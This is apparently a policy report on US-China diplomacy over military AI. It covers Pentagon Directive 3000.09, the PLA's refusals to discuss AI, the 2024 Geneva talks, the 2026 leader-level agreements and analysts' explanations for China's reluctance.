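# US-China talks on military AI, and whether they can be kept apart from the wider rivalry

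## Military AI and the official channels between the two governments

Since about 2020 the United States has been trying to get China to discuss how their armed forces use artificial intelligence. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), at first declined. Most of the progress since then has come from the two countries' leaders, who made a pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, human involvement in major military action. Meanwhile the two countries have kept competing over trade, computer chips and Taiwan, and both are equipping their armed forces with AI. It is unclear how much of this diplomacy can survive the wider rivalry.

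### What counts as military AI

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, and many of the uses are routine back-office ones. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on new technologies, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. His example of a back-office use was the US Army's attempt to have AI assemble the files that promotion boards read, so that people can spend their time judging officers instead of collating paper. Decision aids, which are closer to the fighting, pull information together for senior leaders who have little time.

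A targeting aid helps militaries find things to strike. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the deputy defence secretary made a formal long-term programme in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, describes troops also using general-purpose models like Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to identify likely targets in conflicts such as the war in Iran. The practice came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site.

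An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Bondar and Mande describe Russia's V2U drone as the closest thing to a fully autonomous one. However, they write in one place that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, so it is hard to say how often the V2U selects targets without an operator.

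The distinction between a targeting aid and a weapon is also becoming less clear. Bondar and Mande argue that software should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it picks the target, assigns a drone to it and sets the time while a person only watches, because the decision to strike is made in the software rather than in the drone.

### How military AI could start or widen a war

One danger is a false alarm. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, gives the standard example in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022). A Chinese warning system that relies on AI wrongly reports that US forces are launching a surprise attack. Chinese commanders believe the report and order what they take to be a counterattack, but they have fired first, and the United States now has a real attack to answer. Better engineering and testing of American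 systems would not prevent this, because the faulty system is Chinese, and Allen says the United States knows very little about how the PLA tests its AI.

A malfunction can do similar damage if the other side believes it was a deliberate attack. For example, an American drone boat might misclassify a Chinese patrol ship and fire on it. Officers in Beijing would see the damage but could not inspect the boat's software. They also could not rely on an American statement that the boat had malfunctioned, because a government would say the same after a deliberate attack.

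Bondar and Mande write that human operators cannot process the volume of data or match the pace of decisions that uncrewed warfare will demand. If each side's systems react to the other's within seconds, a skirmish could widen before anyone has checked whether the first report was right. Jamming adds to the pressure to use autonomous systems. As Allen remarked in the Horowitz interview, a remotely piloted craft that loses its link is either useless or autonomous, and a war between two advanced militaries would presumably involve a great deal of jamming. Horowitz, by contrast, thinks decision aids should give leaders more time. That seems right, though it depends on commanders using the extra time to check information rather than to act faster.

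These authors are all reasoning about what might happen, and none points to a US-China clash that AI has caused. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington institute, sorts the dangers differently, into five pathways. In one, separate improvements from AI add up, without any accident, until China holds a military edge. Safety talks do not reduce that danger, and the two governments want opposite outcomes on it.

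The PLA is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout the force. In Chinese military writing, this stage follows mechanized warfare, which engines and armour made possible, and "informationized" warfare, which depends on networks and data. CNAS describes the aim as an edge over the United States, within a larger plan to have a "world-class military" by the middle of the century. Chinese leaders argue that military-civil fusion, their policy of pooling civilian and military technology, gives them an advantage. CNAS is uncertain whether the plan will work. For diplomacy, the ambition matters more than the odds of success, because a military that has built its modernization around AI will be wary of any talks that might restrict it.

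### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

American officials have a published policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is not a ban, though people often take it for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects "a number of news reports" on this point, and Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said that the directive does not prohibit the development of any system.

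What the directive requires is permission, twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service a second review takes place, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers have to verify, among other things, that:

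- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask for more instructions;
- testing covers realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to fool it;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a ship, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them, so a weapon that could choose its own targets could go into service without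 review if nobody plans to use it that way. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

The directive's central phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a further paper, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this calls for a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. It does not call for a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack. Pentagon officials have blurred this distinction. One told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved.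 Any promise to China about human involvement would have the same ambiguity.

According to Horowitz, the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was mostly a matter of good governance, because outsiders suspected the Pentagon of building "killer robots in the basement" and some insiders thought the old directive forbade autonomous weapons. The new text added a flowchart and a working group to guide proposals through the review process, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the secrecy around it. When civil society groups asked whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review, an official declined to comment on individual systems. Outsiders, including Beijing, therefore cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its published procedure.

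The 2023 directive is probably still in force, but that is an inference from the lack of any announcement. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, neither a new version nor word of a delay had been made public. The memorandum calls both for faster adoption of AI and for AI that people can monitor and correct, so it gives little indication of which direction the update should take. Congress may also act. According to NOTUS, a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the bill's passage as uncertain.

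### Who can talk to whom

The obvious channel for military AI runs between the Pentagon and the PLA. The two militaries already meet under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. But Allen disclosed that the PLA twice refused when the Pentagon asked to put AI on the agenda of military talks.

China's foreign ministry has no authority over the PLA. In the United States, the State Department and the Pentagon both answer to the president. The PLA is part of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the party's Central Military Commission, while the foreign ministry is part of the state. A Chinese diplomat can announce a position on military AI but cannot order a general to follow it, or even to attend a meeting about it. The two lines of command meet only at Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the state. A promise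 that binds the PLA therefore has to come from Xi or from the PLA itself, which partly explains why the pledges of 2024 and 2026 came from leaders.

Economic officials have led the talks on AI since September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to the system at the White House later that month, although Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews version, 2026). In November Bessent said that the new dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on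 AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). American officials call the dialogue's subject "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official name for AI since September, while Chinese texts of the same agreements use "AI". Because Treasury and trade officials command no weapons, their channel looks better suited to dealing with trouble with a commercial model than with a collision between two drones.

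Chinese diplomats have said most about military AI at the United Nations. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful arms. In papers from 2016 and 2018, China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. Allen saw a gap between what China said and what it did, since Chinese companies, some of them military-owned, were exporting weapons they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. Even if the Geneva talks produce rules, they give neither military a way to reach the other in a crisis.

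Much of the Geneva debate concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its basic rules apply to all weapons. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and target only the former. They must not attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets and warning civilians where circumstances allow.

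*Segmentation* means that two governments keep cooperating on one issue while they quarrel over others. Bessent attempted this by leaving chip controls out of the alert proposal. *Linkage* means that a government makes progress on one issue depend on another, or suspends talks on one to punish conduct elsewhere. China used linkage in August 2022, when it cut off several military channels over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

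### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- **2018:** At the UN, China backs a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them.
- **From about 2020:** The Pentagon asks the PLA to discuss AI, and the PLA declines.
- **March 2021:** A US national commission on AI recommends talks with the PLA about AI and crisis stability.
- **Late 2021:** Chinese diplomats call at the UN for rules on military AI.
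- **May 2022:** Allen makes the PLA's refusals public.
- **August 2022:** China suspends several military channels after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.
- **January 2023:** The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09.
- **February 2023:** The United States launches its Political Declaration, a non-binding list of good practices for military AI.
- **November 2023:** Presidents Biden and Xi agree to resume military talks and to start talks on AI.
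- **May 2024:** Officials hold the first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- **30 September 2026:** The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*.
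- **November 2026:** By the American account, Trump and Xi agree that humans must be involved in major military action.
- **30 November 2026:** A Pentagon memo sets deadlines for the new command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

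## American requests for talks and China's replies

### The 2021 recommendation and the two refusals

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had created, proposed a forum where American and Chinese officials could discuss military AI. It modeled the forum on the Strategic Security Dialogue, in which American and Russian officials discuss nuclear doctrine, arms control and, more recently, new technologies. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended adding AI's effect on crisis stability to the Russian talks and creating an equivalent forum with China for military, diplomatic and security officials from both countries. The Americans would use the new forum to explain how an unsafe system could cause unintended escalation, and to press for rigorous testing. Each side would also describe where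 it thought a conventional conflict might escalate quickly. The commissioners hoped these discussions would lead to a standing dialogue on practical safeguards for autonomous weapons.

By then, China had spent nearly a decade resisting American attempts to create such a forum. But the commissioners thought it was becoming interested in formal talks on military AI, because Chinese experts had taken part in several Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Another hopeful sign was a 2020 New York Times article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, argued that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI, though neither the article nor the dialogues committed the PLA to anything.

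The Pentagon twice asked the PLA directly to put military AI on the agenda for talks, and the PLA refused both times, according to Allen's 2022 article for CSIS. In Allen's account, the PLA kept the subject off the agenda but did not refuse to meet. Allen gave no dates and named neither the officials involved nor the meetings. One plausible setting is the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the regular meeting between policy officials from the two militaries. These officials met in person in January 2020 and remotely in September 2021, according to the U.S. Air Force, but nothing public connects those rounds to Allen's account.

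Allen was also arguing that readers should stop giving China credit for its calls for AI diplomacy at the United Nations, and the refusals were his best evidence. But he wrote that the exchange was unclassified, like nearly everything the United States tells China through formal channels, so the Pentagon could easily have corrected him. Nobody seems to have done so, and no second official seems to have confirmed the story.

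The nearest thing to corroboration came in December 2024 from Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific. Ratner said American officials had tried to discuss China's military modernization and had met with "explicit refusal", according to Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024). He described similar trouble over space and cyber. He did not mention AI, but a refusal to discuss modernization would presumably cover it, since a Pentagon report released the same day described the PLA as building its next generation of forces around "intelligentized warfare".

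Other officials complained more generally about China's reluctance to talk. One told VOA (2023) that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for meetings between senior leaders, several requests for standing dialogues and nearly ten for working-level meetings. American officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* said China also declined a follow-up meeting after arms control talks in November 2023. The United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and avoid clashes in space. Allen's account is probably right because it fits this pattern, though none of these officials was talking about AI.

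### What Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed, as separate items, to restore military contacts and to have government experts meet on AI. The Pentagon and the PLA resumed their usual meetings, while diplomats and technology officials handled the AI talks.

Press coverage tended to conflate military AI with AI safety in general. Lau wrote in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* (South China Morning Post, December 2023) that the presidents had agreed, without specifics, to work together on regulating military AI. According to the White House (2024), they agreed that the dangers of advanced AI needed attention and that AI should be made safer. This vaguer wording could cover weapons but does not mention them.

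The military contacts resumed quickly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke to his PLA counterpart by video on 21 December 2023, and on 8 and 9 January 2024 the two sides held defense policy talks at the Pentagon, the first in more than two years. Michael Chase, the Pentagon official responsible for China, met Major General Song Yanchao of the Central Military Commission. They were partly there to set the agenda for the year's further exchanges, so this would have been a natural moment to add AI. The Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) does not list AI among the subjects discussed, which were operational safety, the South China Sea, Ukraine, North Korea and Taiwan.

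Allen interviewed Horowitz at CSIS on the second day of those talks, and asked whether a dialogue with China on reducing the risks of military AI was desirable and whether it was likely. Horowitz answered that the Pentagon welcomed more exchanges with the Chinese military, because communication reduces the risk of miscalculation. He treated the coming AI talks separately, describing their subject as "AI safety and general AI capabilities", and said the talks would be a good thing wherever they led. He did not say whether a military AI dialogue was likely, or whether the Pentagon had asked for one that week.

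### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House (2024) and China's foreign ministry each published a readout, or summary, of the meeting, and Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one. The two readouts agree on who attended.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
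| Also present | Commerce Department | Science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Main points | AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | The United Nations should lead on AI governance; protest at American restrictions on China's AI sector |

Neither list includes the Pentagon or the PLA, and neither government's readout mentions armed forces or nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may still have come up, since Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported the day before that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

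The fullest account of what went wrong is *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report that draws on four unnamed attendees. They recalled that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on what advanced technology China can buy.

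Not everyone agrees that hopes for the meeting were high. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published by the Singapore institute RSIS a week after the meeting, described the participants as mid-level officials who were not aiming for any substantive outcome. The way the meeting turned out may also have led people to remember hopes as higher than they were.

Analysts also disagree about whether the right people attended. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" at Geneva and says generalists staffed the channel. The published lists do not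 settle this, because they name agencies and leaders but not whole delegations. They do suggest that Singer's description of the Chinese side is too simple, because the science and industry ministries both sent people.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, takes a kinder view of the meeting. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that it produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He helped arrange the talks, so he has some interest in finding value in them. Neither government listed those areas in its readout, and they held no second meeting to work on them.

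### Why there was no second round

Sullivan puts much of the blame on the change of president. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more laissez-faire approach to AI and did not seem very interested. The Asia Society analysis looks instead at how the two governments organised the talks. On the American side, the channel depended on White House staff and a State Department envoy. The envoy's post ended with the transition, and no agency had both the technical knowledge and the authority to keep the talks going.

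Both explanations are plausible for 2025, but neither explains why no second round took place in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and Trump's inauguration. Most likely, the first meeting had shown that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. American officials would not trade chip controls for promises about AI safety (Singer writes that the United States rejected such a bargain in 2024), and Chinese officials had little interest in talks that excluded the controls.

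The two governments could still agree on something narrow. Sullivan says their nuclear pledge of November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. The negotiation must have begun before Geneva and continued after it, so the failure of one channel did not stop all work on AI.

China brought up AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, raising it as a general area for cooperation, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks followed. American interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its ability to break into computer systems. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an AI dialogue, which would end what *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese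 experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a two-year freeze. Washington did not immediately issue a matching statement. Trump and Xi settled on the dialogue and the incident channel at the White House four months after the Beijing visit.

### Meetings between the two militaries

The two militaries kept meeting for most of 2024. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore on 31 May, and they discussed nuclear weapons, among other subjects. The policy talks moved to Beijing in September. But Military Times (2024) reported that Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos in November, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Chase said the year's mid-level talks covered operational safety, what each side means by certain terms, and crisis communication. He expected "very few areas of genuine cooperation" with the PLA and thought the relationship was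 mostly about keeping competition from turning into conflict.

The Trump administration took up these meetings in its first year. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, met Dong on 31 October 2025, and the next policy talks took place in Washington on 15 and 16 December. Alvaro Smith, Chase's successor, told Major General Ye Jiang that the Pentagon wanted "a wider range" of communication with the PLA, to support strategic stability and calm crises. That might include AI, but the Department of War, as the defence department is now officially called, did not mention it in its *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

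On 30 May 2026, Hegseth told reporters in Singapore that the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about guardrails on AI. He said that guardrail talks were productive but that "it's also our job to run the fastest". He had gone to Beijing with Trump earlier that month and was describing a conversation between the two presidents at which he had been present. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth: US and China Agreed to Keep Talking About AI Guardrails*, the presidents had discussed how to stop bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models, such as Mythos, which is a problem of criminals and hackers more than of armies. Hegseth gave no sign that he had discussed military AI with Dong or anyone else in the PLA.

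By July the Pentagon was describing the relationship as much improved. Robson reported in Stars and Stripes that Smith, speaking at the Chinese embassy in Washington at a party for the PLA's 99th anniversary, called military communication "stronger than it has been in years". Smith spoke of repairing a broken channel through candid conversation and an interest in de-escalation, but Robson does not mention AI. People also use the phrase "military contacts" loosely. The most senior meeting that month, at the Pentagon on 23 July, was between Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Ma Zhaoxu, who is China's executive vice foreign minister and so has no authority over the PLA.

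In September, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the two sides were discussing better communication channels before Xi's trip to Washington. The militaries then met twice in November. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon meeting Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA. Neither government mentioned AI in its account of the meeting. The officers discussed additional channels for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon statement in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Chen Xi, a Chinese defence spokesperson, gave a similar account in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026),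 adding that the officers had discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed.

From 18 to 20 November, the two militaries met in Shanghai under the MMCA, their maritime safety agreement. They reviewed how well each side had followed the existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The ministry did not mention drones or autonomous vessels, though both would fit easily in such a review. On the day the meetings ended, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported the biggest American announcement on military AI in two years, made by the Treasury secretary.

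### Whether military AI has been on a Pentagon-PLA agenda

No public evidence shows that the two militaries have discussed AI. It does not appear in the published accounts of the policy talks of January 2024 and December 2025, or of either meeting in November 2026. The two requests that Allen disclosed are the only known attempts to put AI on a military agenda, and both failed.

Readouts are selective, so this does not prove that officers have never discussed the subject. After Geneva, for example, the White House left out China's protest about restrictions, and the Chinese foreign ministry left out the American complaint about misuse. A conversation about AI between a Pentagon official and a PLA general could also go unreported. This seems unlikely through 2024, because Biden's officials were publicly complaining about what the PLA would not discuss and would have had good reason to announce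 a breakthrough. The absence of AI from more recent readouts is harder to interpret, because the working group of early November discussed how to carry out the presidents' agreements, which by then included an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has asked again. Horowitz welcomed talks in general terms, Ratner complained about modernization, space and cyber, and Smith asked for more communication. None of them is on record as asking the PLA to discuss AI. China may have received few or no such requests since 2022, so it would be a mistake to say it has been refusing them ever since.

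Stokes and Remler wrote as if the military channel had not yet taken up AI. In May 2026 they urged Trump and Xi to refresh the American principles for military AI and to order the "newly revived military-to-military talks" to work out the details. They also described conventional weapons as a new area for US-China talks on AI. Remler is well placed to know, because he led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva meeting. The MMCA working group's next meeting, in 2027, will be an early test of whether the military channel takes up AI. The two militaries agreed on the agenda in Shanghai, but the Chinese defence ministry did not say what was on it.

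## Why China held back

No Chinese official seems to have explained publicly why the PLA kept AI off the agenda. The available explanations come from American analysts and Chinese scholars, most of whom were writing about nuclear weapons or encounters at sea. Applying their arguments to AI takes some guesswork, and several of the explanations could be right at once.

The refusals are puzzling because well-known Chinese figures were calling for talks at about the same time. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, the PLA senior colonel, tied the need for new rules to the growing strength of China's military as it "closes the gap with the United States". Fu Ying, vice chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee in China's legislature, published similar appeals for the two countries to reduce AI's risks together, according to Allen's article for CSIS. In November 2021 the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper,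 told its English-language readers that China's call at the UN to regulate military AI showed "global responsibility". But Zhou and Fu were writing for foreign readers, and probably neither could accept an American invitation on the PLA's behalf.

### Secrecy and the weaker side

In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University, traces China's reluctance to its history as the weaker nuclear power. Wu writes that during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other was about to strike first, and that this fear alone could have started a war neither wanted. Hotlines and launch notifications therefore helped both of them. China had far fewer weapons and came to worry that stronger countries would use arms control to keep it weak.

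Wu's best example is nuclear testing. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into their 1963 test ban treaty before China had built a bomb. By the time China signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the treaty preserved that gap. Wu concludes that Chinese policy puts building a retaliatory force, and keeping it secret, ahead of reassuring rivals. Officials have said much the same. Lo reported in the South China Morning Post in 2020 that Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, blamed American "hostile policies" for China's need to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal.

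Wu does not discuss AI, but the argument applies to it fairly well. In the forum that the American commission proposed in 2021, US officials would have pressed for rigorous testing, and a PLA officer would have had to describe Chinese testing or decline to. The PLA also had weaknesses to hide. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects the obstacles that Chinese defence experts described in 59 journal articles between 2020 and 2022. Those articles were public, so the weaknesses were known in general terms, but an article about obstacles reveals much less than an answer to an American's question about a particular system.

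If secrecy is the reason, China would be expected to avoid talks that require disclosure and accept principles that require none. It would also become more willing to talk as it gets stronger, roughly as Zhou Bo expected. Wu puts the Chinese stockpile at about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* reports his view that China may be entering a "new era" in which it feels secure enough to work on risk reduction. But he thinks Chinese strategists must first believe that their forces could survive an American first strike, and American plans for missile defence make that harder. In the white paper, China insists that transparency about nuclear weapons must remain voluntary.

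### Safer American patrols

Many Chinese analysts think that safety rules mainly help the United States. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China, while the PLA seldom operates near the United States, so a rule that makes encounters safer makes American patrols less risky. One Chinese analyst quoted in International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) said, "Don't come, and then it will be safe". According to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Chinese leaders believe that hotlines and codes of conduct embolden American forces and make their presence look legitimate.

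Some Chinese scholars go further and regard danger as useful. Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, a discussion of newly translated Chinese articles, quotes Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University: "Crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict." Chen and Zhang Tuosheng, of Peking University, both regard the 1995-96 Taiwan Strait crisis as well managed, although the PLA test-fired missiles about 56 kilometres from Taiwan's two main commercial ports. They think the show of force taught Washington how sensitive the issue was. The same reasoning would apply to drones. If American commanders worry that an uncrewed boat might misread a Chinese ship, they have a reason to keep it away from the Chinese coast, and an agreement on how such boats behave would weaken that reason.

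Chinese views on this differ. By 2021, Zhang himself was arguing for more channels and for leaders to agree on the principles of crisis management. The PLA was also willing to discuss crises in 2020, when it joined a new Crisis Communications Working Group with the Pentagon. International Crisis Group notes that the working group was meant to cover crisis prevention and management, and that Chinese officials had become willing to use the word "crisis". This was around the time China was refusing to discuss AI, so a general dislike of safety talks cannot fully explain those refusals.

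The patrol argument is more convincing about details. If it is right, China will resist specific rules for drones and AI-piloted aircraft near its coast, but may accept agreements that don't affect patrols. China will also talk when it is the one in danger. In the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack, the PLA welcomed a reassuring call from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take the US defence secretary's call.

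### Credit for calling for talks

In the CSIS article, Allen suspects, more simply, that China has little incentive to "substantively engage" because the United States already publishes a good deal about how it reduces the risks of its own military AI, and China already earns praise for calling for dialogue. His example of the praise is a book by Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford AI researcher, which cited China's public diplomacy as an encouraging sign.

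Allen's argument explains why China had little to lose by staying away, but it doesn't explain how attending would have harmed China unless it is combined with the secrecy argument or the patrol argument. It also treats China as a single strategist who calls for talks in public and blocks them in private. Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, doubts that civilian scholars who favour risk reduction share an outlook with top PLA officers. The people calling for talks may have been sincere but not the ones who made the decision.

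Allen's own article partly tested whether public pressure would work. He published the refusals so that other countries would know "China is the one refusing to talk", which should have made further refusals more damaging to China's reputation. Nothing visible changed for 18 months, and when the two presidents did agree on AI talks, the PLA did not take part. The test was weak, since an article on a think tank's website may not have hurt China's reputation much. But Wu says the first Trump administration's attempts to shame China into nuclear negotiations in 2020 also failed, and he thinks public pressure confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political weapon.

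### Who in China could agree

A request to add an agenda item may have reached people who lacked the authority to agree to it. The foreign ministry cannot commit the PLA, and PLA officers below the top also have little freedom to decide, while more American officers can make decisions in real time, according to Freeman and McFarland. A lower-level Chinese official who dealt directly with a foreign government would risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to respond until the top leadership has settled on a position.

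Wuthnow describes a related mismatch in which American negotiators like to begin with concrete steps and build confidence from there, while the Chinese side wants to agree on principles first. Proposals for hotlines and similar measures therefore make little progress in the Chinese bureaucracy unless the leaders have already reached a political understanding. If he is right, requests from the Pentagon should fail and agreements between presidents should succeed, with lower-level officials following the presidents' lead.

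AI makes the coordination harder because so many agencies have a stake in it. China's delegation to Geneva in 2024 drew on at least six government and party bodies, none of them military. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), by the Peking University political scientist Qi Haotian, describes military AI as a problem of coordination across many departments and calls for experts' findings to get past "bureaucratic barriers" and into military decisions. The departments may well disagree with one another, but Qi does not say so, and outsiders have no way of seeing it.

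Xi's purge of the PLA may have made talks harder by removing the generals Americans would talk to. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left only Xi and one general on the Central Military Commission, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, which counts more than 100 senior officers purged or missing since 2022. The legislature stripped Zhang and Liu of their state military posts on 28 August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

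The purge came after the original refusals, so it cannot explain them, and it did not stop the two militaries from meeting. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a survey of the PLA's foreign contacts, attributes 80 percent of the PLA's senior meetings in 2025 to the defence minister, Dong Jun, including his talks with Hegseth, and the working-level groups met as usual in November 2026. But the purge may have limited what such meetings could decide. In 2021 the Pentagon insisted that the US defence secretary's proper counterpart was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, who commands forces, and not the defence minister, who ranks lower. By that standard, Xi removed the people Dong's US counterparts would have needed to reach a decision, leaving himself as almost the only person who could approve a new subject.

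### "Winning" and the fear of containment

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks both countries are caught in a *security dilemma*, a problem the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. Two states may each want only to be safe, but no authority stands above them and neither can be sure what the other intends. When one arms itself as a precaution, the other sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less secure.

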